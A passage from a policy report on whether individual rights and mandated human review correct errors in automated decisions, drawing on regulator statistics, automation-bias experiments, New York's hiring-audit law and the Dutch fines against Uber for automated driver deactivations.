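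Ireland's Data Protection Commission received 16,160 new cases in 2025, 45% more than the year before, and 3,385 of them became formal complaints, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). It concluded 2,569 complaints that year, about two-thirds of which dated from earlier years. Of the complaints under the GDPR, 42% were about requests to see data, 17% about erasure and 16% about fair processing.

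Automated decisions are not among these three categories, but complaints about them may be counted as access complaints, because a request for the logic behind a decision is a request for access. The Data Protection Commission found that most access complaints grew out of some other dispute, such as one with an employer or over money. People seem to use the right of access in conflicts that data protection law does not settle, so a complaint about access may really be about a refused loan.

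The Irish regulator also applies the right to correct data narrowly, to facts that someone can prove true or false and usually not to opinions or subjective assessments. Its examples are mostly medical diagnoses, but a credit agency could argue that a credit score is an opinion too.

AI has recently made it much easier to complain. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, received 2,725 complaints in 2025, up from 555, and linked the increase to AI tools, according to Agence Europe's *EDPS reports a sharp increase in complaints* (2026). Only 133 were admissible, 23% more than the year before. The Irish regulator saw the same trend and warned that AI tools often produce inaccurate or invalid requests. It is on course for more than 20,000 cases in 2026, according to the Irish Examiner's *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission* (2026).

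In the model, these tools raise the share of people who contest and lower the share who win. They also slow every other complaint, because the same staff read them all. Better tools might produce better complaints, and then the regulators' budgets would limit how many errors get corrected.

Few cases end in a fine. The privacy organisation noyb calculated in *Data Protection Day* (2025) that national authorities imposed one in 1.3% of their cases between 2018 and 2023. The share ranged from 0.03% in the Netherlands to 6.84% in Slovakia. noyb brings many complaints itself and wants tougher enforcement, but it based the calculation on official statistics. Fines are a poor measure of what complainants get, because someone who wants to see a file held by a company is usually satisfied when the company hands it over, and authorities settle many complaints that way.

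The fines vary enormously in size. National authorities imposed 2,161 of them in 2025, worth more than €1.1 billion in total, according to the country figures in the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of the EDPB, the board that coordinates these authorities. Four Irish fines made up €531 million of the total. Slovakia imposed 542 fines averaging about €870 each, an amount that a large company could treat as an ordinary expense.

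### New York's hiring law

A transparency duty does not depend on anyone contesting a decision, but somebody still has to check that companies comply. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers automated tools that employers use for hiring and promotion. An employer must have the tool independently audited for racial and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

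For an early study, *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for these documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, which applies only if a tool replaces human judgement or substantially assists it. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this test if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule people. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool meets the test, so an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the law required one.

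The New York State Comptroller later examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city agency mostly waited for complaints and often didn't receive them. When the auditors made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the agency. The agency also found only one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

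The low number of violations the city had recorded was therefore weak evidence of compliance. New York had enacted a system duty but relied on complaints to enforce it, so the duty had the main weakness of an individual right. Rejected applicants had to suspect that a tool was involved, know about the law and reach the right office. The agency has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

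### Does an explanation help people contest?

Two studies from 2026 argue that an explanation alone rarely gives people enough to contest a decision. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, covering jobs, credit, housing, healthcare, criminal justice, public benefits and online platforms. Stewart recorded how much evidence the affected people obtained about the system and whether they won. Wins included judgments, regulators' findings and settlements of at least $50,000.

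| Access to evidence | Won | Lost | Still running | Success rate in finished cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

All six cases lost with full access were against online platforms, which American law shields from liability for much of what they host. Evidence therefore doesn't help if the law gives the person no claim.

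The gap between 9% and the other rates probably overstates how much evidence helps plaintiffs. Stewart says selection effects almost certainly explain the association, since people with strong cases are more likely to obtain evidence and to continue their cases. The lowest rate is based on only 11 finished cases. Stewart also coded all the cases alone, and in borderline ones counted access as partial if the plaintiffs could make specific, testable claims about the system. Plaintiffs who can do that already have a promising case, so the coding may account for some of the gap.

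One popular kind of explanation, called a counterfactual, tells people what change would have altered the result, for example that the bank would have approved their loan if their income had been $5,000 higher. The EU's Court of Justice suggested something similar in the Dun & Bradstreet case. In a philosophical paper, *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) argue that counterfactual explanations can help people plan their next application but are an inefficient way to find errors in the data or the computation.

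The bank might truthfully tell Ines that she would have got the loan with €300 more income a month. It might also be true that she would have got it without the unpaid phone bill listed on her file by mistake. If the bank gives her only the first explanation, she learns how to qualify next year but not that the refusal was wrong. A copy of her data would show her the bill, so the explanation is more useful if she also uses her right of access.

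Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions. Ines could then ask what would have happened without the bill. Stewart recommends something similar, so that people can gather evidence before they hire a lawyer. This would help with errors in a single file, but a few questions about one case would not reveal unfair treatment of a whole group.

Neither study measured the effect of an explanation directly. To do that, researchers would have to give randomly chosen applicants different kinds of explanation after a refusal, then count how many contested the refusal and how many won.

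### Why repeat litigants win

The legal scholar Marc Galanter argued in a 1974 essay, *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, that litigation favours "repeat players", who often have similar cases, over "one-shotters", who go to court once. A bank that deals with hundreds of challenges a year has standard replies, experienced lawyers and a good idea of what each case is worth. Ines has to learn everything from scratch for one €8,000 loan.

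A repeat player can also choose which cases to fight. If the bank thinks a court might rule against its scoring method, it can offer Ines her loan and save its arguments for a weaker opponent. She would be sensible to accept, since she wants the loan and gets nothing from a precedent. Over many years, the decided cases tend to favour the bank, even though it gave many people what they asked for. This is Galanter's most troubling point for anyone who hopes that individual rights will correct whole systems, because the strongest challenges are the most likely to be settled privately.

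The people and agencies challenging the algorithms won 85% of the finished cases in Stewart's sample. This is compatible with his argument, because public agencies are repeat players too. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, for example, won a $365,000 settlement from the tutoring company iTutorGroup in 2023. Its lawyers could compare many applicants' results and show that the company's software rejected older ones, a pattern no applicant could have seen from a single rejection. Group litigation can give private individuals some of the same advantages.

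Institutions can also resist challenges without winning in court. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 disputes over AI systems, chosen from 87 candidates in academic studies, news reports and a public database of AI incidents. The organisations denied responsibility, played down the harm, defended the algorithm, restricted people's ability to challenge it, avoided scrutiny, or made small concessions and delayed. Pi and colleagues found that success was often partial or reversible, and they advise campaigners to keep up the pressure after an initial victory. They looked for well-documented, high-impact disputes, so their sample cannot show how often ordinary challenges succeed, but people without publicity probably do worse.

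### Deterrence and dignity

Supporters of individual rights can reply that counting claims leaves out much of what rights do. A bank that knows applicants may ask for reasons might test its software more carefully before using it. In the model, this would reduce the error rate and leave the three shares unchanged. Even a small deterrent effect could matter more than all the successful challenges together. If the right led the deployer to cut errors from 5% to 4% of decisions, it would prevent 1,000 errors, nearly seven times the 150 it corrects.

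This reply is strong in principle, but there is little evidence that the effect exists. At $85,000 a year, the deployer in the example has almost no financial reason to be careful. In noyb's survey of data protection professionals, 61.5% said that fines on other organisations would influence their own company's compliance. That supports deterrence by fines, which are rare, but doesn't show that requests for reviews have the same effect. If deterrence worked well, most of the remaining decisions would be right and challenges to them would usually fail. The Medicare Advantage figures suggest otherwise, although missing documents may account for some of the reversals.

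The other reply is that institutions respect people's dignity when they give them reasons and a hearing, because this treats them as owed an answer. That can matter even to those who lose. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) draws on research by the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people accept unfavourable decisions more readily when they understand the reasons and feel heard. Abiri concludes that a credible second look helps people see power as rightful, and that accuracy alone cannot achieve this.

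The number of successful challenges does not measure this benefit, but the benefit may not always go to the person affected. The deployer also gains when people accept its decisions. Abiri asks for impartial reviewers and for remedies that correct the rules as well as the outcome. Under the GDPR, by contrast, the reviewer works for the company and does not have to change the rules or the outcome. A courteous review that changes nothing may leave people content with a wrong decision, so that fewer of them contest it.

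## Does mandated human review keep humans in control of decisions?

A rule that a person must review automated decisions has two aims. One is to correct errors, such as a bank's software wrongly refusing someone a loan. The other, which addresses the structural concern, is to keep people in authority over how the bank decides. Human review can correct errors if the reviewer has enough time, evidence and power, and it works best for people who contest a decision. It does much less to keep people in authority, because reviewers tend to follow whichever system their employer has installed.

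The aims of correcting errors and keeping humans in control can conflict. Suppose a judge receives a computer's estimate of how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, and the estimate is better than her own judgement. If she always accepts it, she makes fewer mistakes than if she ignored it, but she has given up the decision. Most experiments on human review measure accuracy, so they are better evidence about error correction than about control.

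Human control also depends on the reviewer's position. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes between people in the loop, who approve each decision; people on the loop, who monitor the system and step in for exceptions; and people over the loop, who set the system's objectives and check its overall results. Someone over the loop has the most influence on the system but learns late about harm to any one person. The GDPR's right to human intervention gives one person a reviewer for one case but does not put anyone over the loop.

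### How people respond to a machine's advice

Automation bias leads people either to overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm or to follow its wrong advice despite evidence against it. The clearest estimate of how often people follow wrong advice comes from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

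| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group got more than half of the mammograms wrong. The experiment probably overstates the everyday danger, because doctors would soon stop trusting a product that was wrong 30% of the time. It also doesn't show how the radiologists would have done alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy well below what they achieved without any advice.

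People also reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the public with US Army cadets at West Point. The public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, but both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. These percentages appear to include trials in which the advice was correct, so they aren't comparable with the radiologists' error rates. Something in the cadets' training or experience seems to protect them against automation bias, but it didn't make them similarly more willing to accept good advice.

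Even experts assigned to check an AI system's output miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked a system's ratings of teaching videos, and some of the ratings contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Noticing an error often didn't change the experts' own ratings, of which they revised only 21% where the system was wrong and 17% where it was right. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of planted errors.

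Effort is part of the explanation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when the correction took extra work, or when they thought well of AI in general. Making the work easier doesn't necessarily solve the problem, though. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a display that spelled out a task's requirements and the AI's assumptions. Users found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

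These results may not apply to a loan officer with years of practice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people from Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, who had no stake in questions such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing work like their own found much weaker bias or none. The survey attributes the difference to many participants having no incentive to check properly. That is encouraging only if reviewers in banks and benefits offices have such an incentive. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), research on how people oversee AI in real workplaces is just beginning.

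### When a second look adds errors

The legal scholar Aziz Huq argued in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that there is no general justification for a right to have a person decide. One difficulty is that a human appeal can add errors, because a reviewer who is less accurate than the machine will overturn some correct decisions. Huq thought the evidence tentatively favoured a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead.

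Whether review adds errors depends on how many decisions were wrong to begin with. It reduces the total only if:

share of decisions that are wrong × share of errors caught > share that are right × share wrongly overturned

If reviewers object to decisions at the rates in *EduPanel* and overturn everything they object to, then in a set of 1,000 decisions with 50 errors, they correct 22 errors but overturn 95 correct decisions. The number of errors rises from 50 to 123. At these rates, review reduces errors only if more than about 19% of the decisions are wrong.

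Contested decisions may well pass that threshold. If half of 1,000 contested decisions are wrong, the same reviewers fix 220 of them and wrongly reverse 50 correct ones, so errors fall from 500 to 330. People who contest can also supply evidence the machine never had, as some doctors do in Medicare Advantage appeals. A right that people have to invoke therefore has an advantage in correcting errors over a rule that somebody must check every case.

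Accuracy becomes a weaker reason for having humans check every case as AI systems improve. In a trial published in 2024, 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Models have improved a great deal since. The case for letting doctors keep the final decision will increasingly have to rest on something other than accuracy, such as responsibility or the patient's wishes.

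### Review as permission to automate

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, makes the best-known case against relying on reviewers. Green surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" human input. None of the seven defined "meaningful". (Colorado's 2026 act, which came later, does define human review.)

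Green argues that human review policies expect people to spot bad recommendations and replace them with better decisions, which most evidence suggests they cannot reliably do. Green concludes that the policies legitimise systems they cannot correct, because an agency with doubts about an algorithm can add a reviewer and adopt it anyway.

The main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court had concerns about the program's errors and biases but let judges consider its scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction in this reasoning. If the score may not alter the sentence, judges have no reason to use it, and if it may, the court has not resolved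 its concerns about the score's quality.

Reviewers can also be blamed for a system's errors. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the force disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and he and the suppliers were responsible for deploying it. *Human Control over Automation* (Koulu, 2020) finds that EU policy similarly relies on human oversight despite decades of research on its limits. In Koulu's view, this is partly because people associate human agency with legitimate legal decisions.

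It is harder to show that review rules cause governments to adopt bad systems. Agencies under pressure to save money might have bought the same software without promising any review, and Green does not compare them with agencies in places that did not require review.

Green's evidence on overrides also has different implications for the two aims. Police in London believed far too many facial recognition matches, which is automation bias. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and so detained more people. A 2018 study by Stevenson found that judges in Kentucky followed a risk tool's recommendations for a while and then drifted back towards their old habits. Green counts such overrides as failures of oversight, and they are failures for a defendant who stays in jail unnecessarily. But they also show that people as independent as judges can keep their authority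 over decisions.

Most reviewers have much less independence. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists mistaken assumptions about oversight, each with a real example. Five of them are especially relevant to the rights discussed here:

| Mistaken assumption | Example |
|---|---|
| Overseers have the authority to decide | An algorithm gave about 40% of British students lower exam grades than their teachers had predicted in 2020. The exam regulator's external advisers had no power to change it. |
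| Overseers have the means to override the system | Polish job centres used software to sort jobseekers into three groups from 2014 to 2019. Advisers were overworked, and some managers discouraged or banned overrides. |
| Overseers want to protect the people affected | Australia's Robodebt scheme sent welfare recipients automated debt notices from 2016 to 2019. Targets rewarded the number of notices, and many employees processed them without proper review. |
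| Explanations improve oversight | In an experiment with 220 clinicians, wrong advice about antidepressants did more damage when a simple explanation came with it. |
| Oversight makes up for a faulty system | IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended unsafe cancer treatments, and many doctors lacked the time or understanding to challenge it. |

Warning staff in Poland and Australia about automation bias would have achieved little, because their managers wanted them to agree with the software. Article 14 of the AI Act requires designers to help overseers stay alert to that bias, but it doesn't address managers who want staff to agree. The EDPS also suggests that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it decided alone. That would extend protection to many of the people whom the word "solely" excludes from Article 22 of the GDPR, although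 the paper offers practical advice, not a legal interpretation.

### Seventy-two seconds a case

Suppose a reviewer has to approve 400 decisions in an eight-hour day. Without breaks, the reviewer has 72 seconds for each case. That is long enough to check that the name and income on a form match the file, but not to read an applicant's bank statements and phone her about them. If a proper review takes 20 minutes, the reviewer can do 24 a day, or 6% of the cases.

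The benefits office from the first chapter would have more time for each case, but still only a tenth of what it had before. When 100 caseworkers made 100,000 decisions a year, each case got about an hour and 45 minutes, assuming 220 working days. If the ten remaining caseworkers had to review every decision, each would get ten and a half minutes. *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability*, an article in Tech Policy Press, argues that an organisation with enough staff to review every decision faithfully would not need to automate, since the reviewers could decide the cases themselves.

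This goes a little too far, because checking an answer can be quicker than finding it, and some cases are simple. But the savings from automation come largely from people spending less time on each case, so employers have a strong reason to keep reviews short. If a law requires review but sets no minimum time or staffing, the employer decides how much human judgement remains.

The office could instead review only a sample. If it gave 24 randomly chosen cases a day a full 20 minutes each, it might notice after a few weeks that the software misreads irregular earnings. The EDPS warns that sampling finds harm only after it has happened and does not help people whose cases are not chosen. Sampling is therefore a weak substitute for an individual's right to review, but a good way to learn how a system behaves.

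Human review gives people less control when the software's scores determine which cases they see. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, guidance on recruitment from the UK's data protection regulator, says that human involvement must cover every candidate, not just those with high scores. An employer who reads only the applications that the software ranks highly may look thorough, but nobody considers the people it rejected.

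### How reviewing wears away skill

In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem that both Green and the EDPS consider central. Organisations install an automatic system because it does a job better than people, then ask people to make sure it is doing the job properly. She wrote that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task". Operators also lose practice at the work, so they are least prepared when the system fails and they have to take over.

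The benefits office shows how this could happen. A caseworker who decides 1,000 cases a year learns what a seasonal worker's earnings look like and which documents tend to be misleading. After the office automates, she sees the software's answer before she has formed her own. That answer is usually fine, so she checks less over the years. Her new colleagues have never decided a case alone, so they have little to compare the software's answers with, and overrides become rare. Managers may take this as proof that the software hardly needs checking and cut the number of reviewers again.

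Mandated human review can therefore contribute to the loss of control it is meant to remedy. The law preserves a post with the power to overrule the software, while the knowledge needed to use that power disappears. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they depend on human work. By their argument, a reviewer without that knowledge would provide very little protection, because the office could replace her with almost anyone.

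The evidence for loss of skill is weaker than the evidence for automation bias. In the best-known study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations that experienced doctors performed without AI before and after four Polish endoscopy centres began using it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before and 22.4% after. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload might account for some of the fall. These doctors still performed every examination themselves, so people who only approve a machine's results would presumably lose skill faster.

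Other researchers treat the loss of skill as a long-term risk rather than an established effect. *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy*, a pilot interview study, describes it this way and reports that most participants did not fear losing their clinical autonomy. But people may not notice a gradual decline in their own abilities, especially if the software compensates for it.

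Regular practice without the software can slow the decline. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software security, says reviewers should be able to do the task unaided and should practise it on a schedule. In the benefits office, each caseworker might decide 50 cases a year without seeing the software's answer. At an hour and 45 minutes per case, this would take each caseworker about 11 working days a year, so few offices are likely to do it unless the law requires it.

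### Where review works

Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect to investigate. Green acknowledges that an evaluation found they overrode many of the tool's errors. They had full discretion over these decisions, and they had information about the family from the neglect report as well as the score.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a more recent success. A court can enter a default judgment against a debtor who does not answer a lawsuit, but somebody should first check that the creditor has the right address, the right balance and a claim within the time limit. The study gave reviewers an AI assistant that cited the relevant passages. Their accuracy rose by 6%, the time they spent on each requirement fell by over a quarter, and they made 62% fewer errors about one of the balances. Checking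 a creditor's claim with a machine's help is easier than checking a machine's verdict unaided. This kind of review also protects debtors who never contest anything and so would not benefit from an individual right.

These cases suggest that reviewers need the authority to overrule the software without asking a manager or missing a target. They also need to see the original documents and, where possible, record a judgement before seeing the software's answer. California's SB 947 partly addresses this with its duty to corroborate.

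Reviewers also need enough time, and someone has to check whether they are using it well. An office can record how long each review takes and how often reviewers disagree with the software, but the override rate alone doesn't show whether they are catching its errors. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. If the system is right 95% of the time, that rate could be ideal. If it is wrong in 20 cases out of 100 and the police override five, at least 15 errors get through.

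To find out which it is, an office needs to know the right answer for some cases. Airports solve this by projecting images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans and counting how many the screeners catch. A benefits office could similarly plant wrongful refusals among its files. The method works less well for decisions without an agreed answer, such as which of two job candidates is the fairer choice. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that in those cases it is hard to establish that the software unduly influenced anybody.

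The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights took up these conditions in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026. The committee of MPs and peers found that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough. A reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a British government science adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds in *Human rights in the loop* (2026) that the reviewer must have permission to act on that view and the practical power to do so in the time available.

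The committee did not expect better reviewers to be enough. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it also called for an AI bill, a new regulator, bans on some uses and official approval of high-risk systems before deployment. Most of these are prohibitions or duties concerning AI systems, but the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, described the aim in individual terms. In the committee's announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, he said it was fundamentally about making sure that "you, as an individual" know when AI is used in decisions that affect you, and can get redress. The government had two months to respond, and the deadline passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International.

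### Who chooses the system

The most direct evidence about authority comes from an experiment by the European Commission's research centre, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to avoid discrimination, some from an ordinary one that discriminated, and some had no AI. The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one.

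EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission unit that summarised the results, concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. The participants tended to put their company's interests before fairness. The fair system did reduce bias against one gender, so an employer could change who got hired by replacing the software while keeping the same overseers. In this experiment, then, whoever chose the system held much of the real authority.

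That person is human too, so people remain in control in one sense, but this is the kind of control that worries Smuha, in which a few people settle in advance what many officials used to decide case by case. Requiring those officials to review the results doesn't restore their discretion if they nearly always agree, and it gives them no say over the system even when they disagree.

The evidence therefore supports human review as a way to correct errors, mainly for people who contest a decision before a reviewer with the time, evidence and authority to change it. It does not support review as a way to keep human authority over how decisions are made. If a reviewer at the bank decides that Ines's irregular income counted too heavily against her, she gets her €8,000, but the software will give the next decorator's income the same weight unless somebody with power over the system changes it.

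## When do individual claims change a whole system?

A successful claim usually changes the result for one person. It can change the whole system if an organisation combines many complaints and a court or regulator then stops the practice for everyone or makes it expensive. The strongest evidence is a complaint on behalf of 171 French Uber drivers, which led to three fines totalling almost €1.125 billion. In Australia, welfare recipients won appeals against unlawful automated debts for more than two years while the government kept issuing the same kind of debt to other people.

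### The Uber complaint

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, complained to CNIL, the French data protection authority, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the group extended the complaint in 2021. The complaint covered what Uber told drivers about their data, its transfers of data outside the EU, and its automated decisions to block drivers' accounts.

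Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main European base leads cross-border cases. Uber's main European base is in Amsterdam, so the case passed to the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP). The AP began investigating in April 2021, according to Taylor Wessing's *Dutch DPA imposes record breaking fine of EUR 290 million*, and issued three fines.

| Decision | Fine | Ground |
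|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2023 | €10 million | Failure to inform drivers properly about their data |
| 22 July 2024 | €290 million | Transfers of drivers' data to the United States without adequate protection |
| 17 August 2026 | €824.99 million | Automated deactivation of accounts, and too little information about it |

Uber received the first fine partly because it had made it needlessly complicated for drivers to access their own data, as Digital Watch's *Dutch DPA fines Uber €10 million for privacy violations* reports.

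The third fine concerned events between 2018 and 2022, when, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers flagged for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. If the ratings stayed low, it deactivated them permanently. The AP found that no human took part in these decisions and that they cut off the drivers' income from Uber. The decisions therefore broke the GDPR's prohibition on solely automated decisions with significant effects.

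Uber has appealed. According to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber said that its policies include human review and let drivers dispute a suspension. It said that suspensions for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to inflate a fare, were usually brief, and that a person always reviewed the case before a driver suspected of fraud lost an account permanently. Uber also denied that it had ever automated permanent deactivation. But according to Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*, Uber said that it *no longer* deactivated accounts permanently through automated systems alone. That would imply that it once did, so the appeal may depend partly on what happened to drivers with low ratings.

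Uber also considers the fine disproportionate because the software affected few drivers. It said it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes other years and drivers the software suspended for suspected fraud, and the AP has not published a total. Still, if 2021 was typical, the software removed only about 630 drivers for low ratings over five years, and the fine comes to €1.3 million per driver.

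The AP based the fine on Uber's turnover, which was about €44.5 billion in 2025, rather than on the drivers' losses. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, the fine was about 1.85% of turnover, and the legal maximum is 4%. A fine this large creates a much stronger incentive than individual claims usually can. In the earlier example, repairing the software saved the deployer money only if each successful challenge cost it nearly $18,000. This fine, Uber's third, amounts to about €4.8 million for each driver who complained.

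Uber may end up paying much less. It is also contesting the 2023 and 2024 fines. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis that found companies had overturned or were challenging close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far.

### What changed at Uber

According to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), Uber has stopped the violations. That helps drivers across Europe, including those who never complained or knew about the case. It also partly addresses the structural concern, because Uber can no longer use software alone to end a driver's income from the platform.

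The fine cannot have ended the practice, because it came about four years after the period it covers. The investigation might have, since it had been running since April 2021 and Uber could expect a penalty. Several drivers had also sued Uber in Amsterdam. Or Uber may have had its own reasons, such as complaints from good drivers it did not want to lose. The fine will probably mainly affect other companies, which now know what a similar system could cost them.

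Uber can still lawfully score drivers, set a minimum rating and deactivate those who fall below it, as long as a person takes a real part in the decision. The prohibition and the fine don't specify how many reviewers Uber needs or how long they should spend on each driver, so the reviews could still be cursory.

The drivers also receive nothing from the fines. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group that helped them obtain their data, is preparing a class action to seek compensation, Sterling reports.

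The decision on deactivations came six years after the complaint, and by then a driver who lost an account in 2018 had waited eight years. New EU rules should shorten such cases. heise's *GDPR* calls binding deadlines for cross-border investigations perhaps the most important change. The lead authority will normally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, and up to 12 more in complex cases. If those deadlines had applied in April 2021, the AP would have had to produce a draft by about July 2023, even with the full extension.

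### How workers pooled their data

The drivers first had to find out how Uber was making its decisions, which they did by using their right of access. The responses to access requests become far more useful when people compare them.

Suppose 50 drivers each obtain the record of their own deactivation. One driver's record shows that Uber blocked the account four seconds after the average rating fell below 4.6. The driver cannot tell from this whether a staff member happened to be watching. If all 50 records show the same threshold and a delay of a few seconds, at all hours, it is very unlikely that anybody looked at these cases before Uber blocked the accounts.

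Six Uber drivers went to court in Amsterdam to get their data and information about how the company matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. Drivers for Ola, an Indian competitor, brought a similar case. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered both companies to disclose specified data and meaningful information about some of their automated systems (Turki, 2026, *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*).

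In a related case, four drivers challenged Uber's decision to deactivate their accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that it had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention for three of the four. Uber had not heard the drivers or shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the result. Requiring Uber to prove that its reviews were genuine mattered a great deal because the company controlled the evidence about them.

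Workers also use the right of access in disputes that have little to do with data protection. *Worker data rights under the GDPR and beyond*, published in December 2025 by the Friedrich Ebert Foundation, a German political foundation, covers ten countries. Several of its national reports show workers using access requests to gather evidence for the labour courts. In Italy, a platform worker used data obtained this way to become the first in the country whom a court recognised as an employee. The foundation notes that access requests are particularly valuable where courts have no procedure for making an employer hand over documents before a trial.

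A dispute over employment status is closer to the structural concern than one over a single deactivation, because it affects the balance of power between a platform and its workers. A ruling that one rider is an employee does not automatically reclassify the others, but they can cite it in their own claims, and it gives the platform a reason to change its contracts.

### The proposal to limit access requests

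The European Commission's Digital Omnibus would make this strategy harder. According to FES, the proposal would let an organisation charge a fee or refuse a request if somebody seemed to be exploiting the right of access for purposes other than data protection. An employer could then argue that a worker really wanted evidence for an employment dispute. The Dutch courts rejected a similar argument that Uber made in Amsterdam, where its opponents wanted to combine their data and strengthen their bargaining position. The EU's Court of Justice also held in 2023 that a patient could obtain his dental records even if he wanted them for a malpractice claim.

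The Commission has a real problem to solve. Some people send access requests mainly to burden an opponent or extract a settlement, and AI tools have made requests and complaints much easier to write. But the proposal would weaken the link between individual rights and collective action, because a worker who shares data with a union nearly always wants to do more than check that the data are correct.

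Turki describes a study in which Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec of the European Trade Union Institute applied the Commission's proposals to four workplace cases that workers or regulators had won, including those against Uber and Ola. They concluded that workers would have had to write more specific requests, challenge refusals or find a lawyer to see information the company already held. Uber could also have defended its deactivations more easily under the wider contract exception that the Commission proposed for Article 22. The institute represents a trade union perspective, and nobody can be certain how judges would have applied the proposed rules, but it is fairly clear that the proposals would have made these cases harder for workers.

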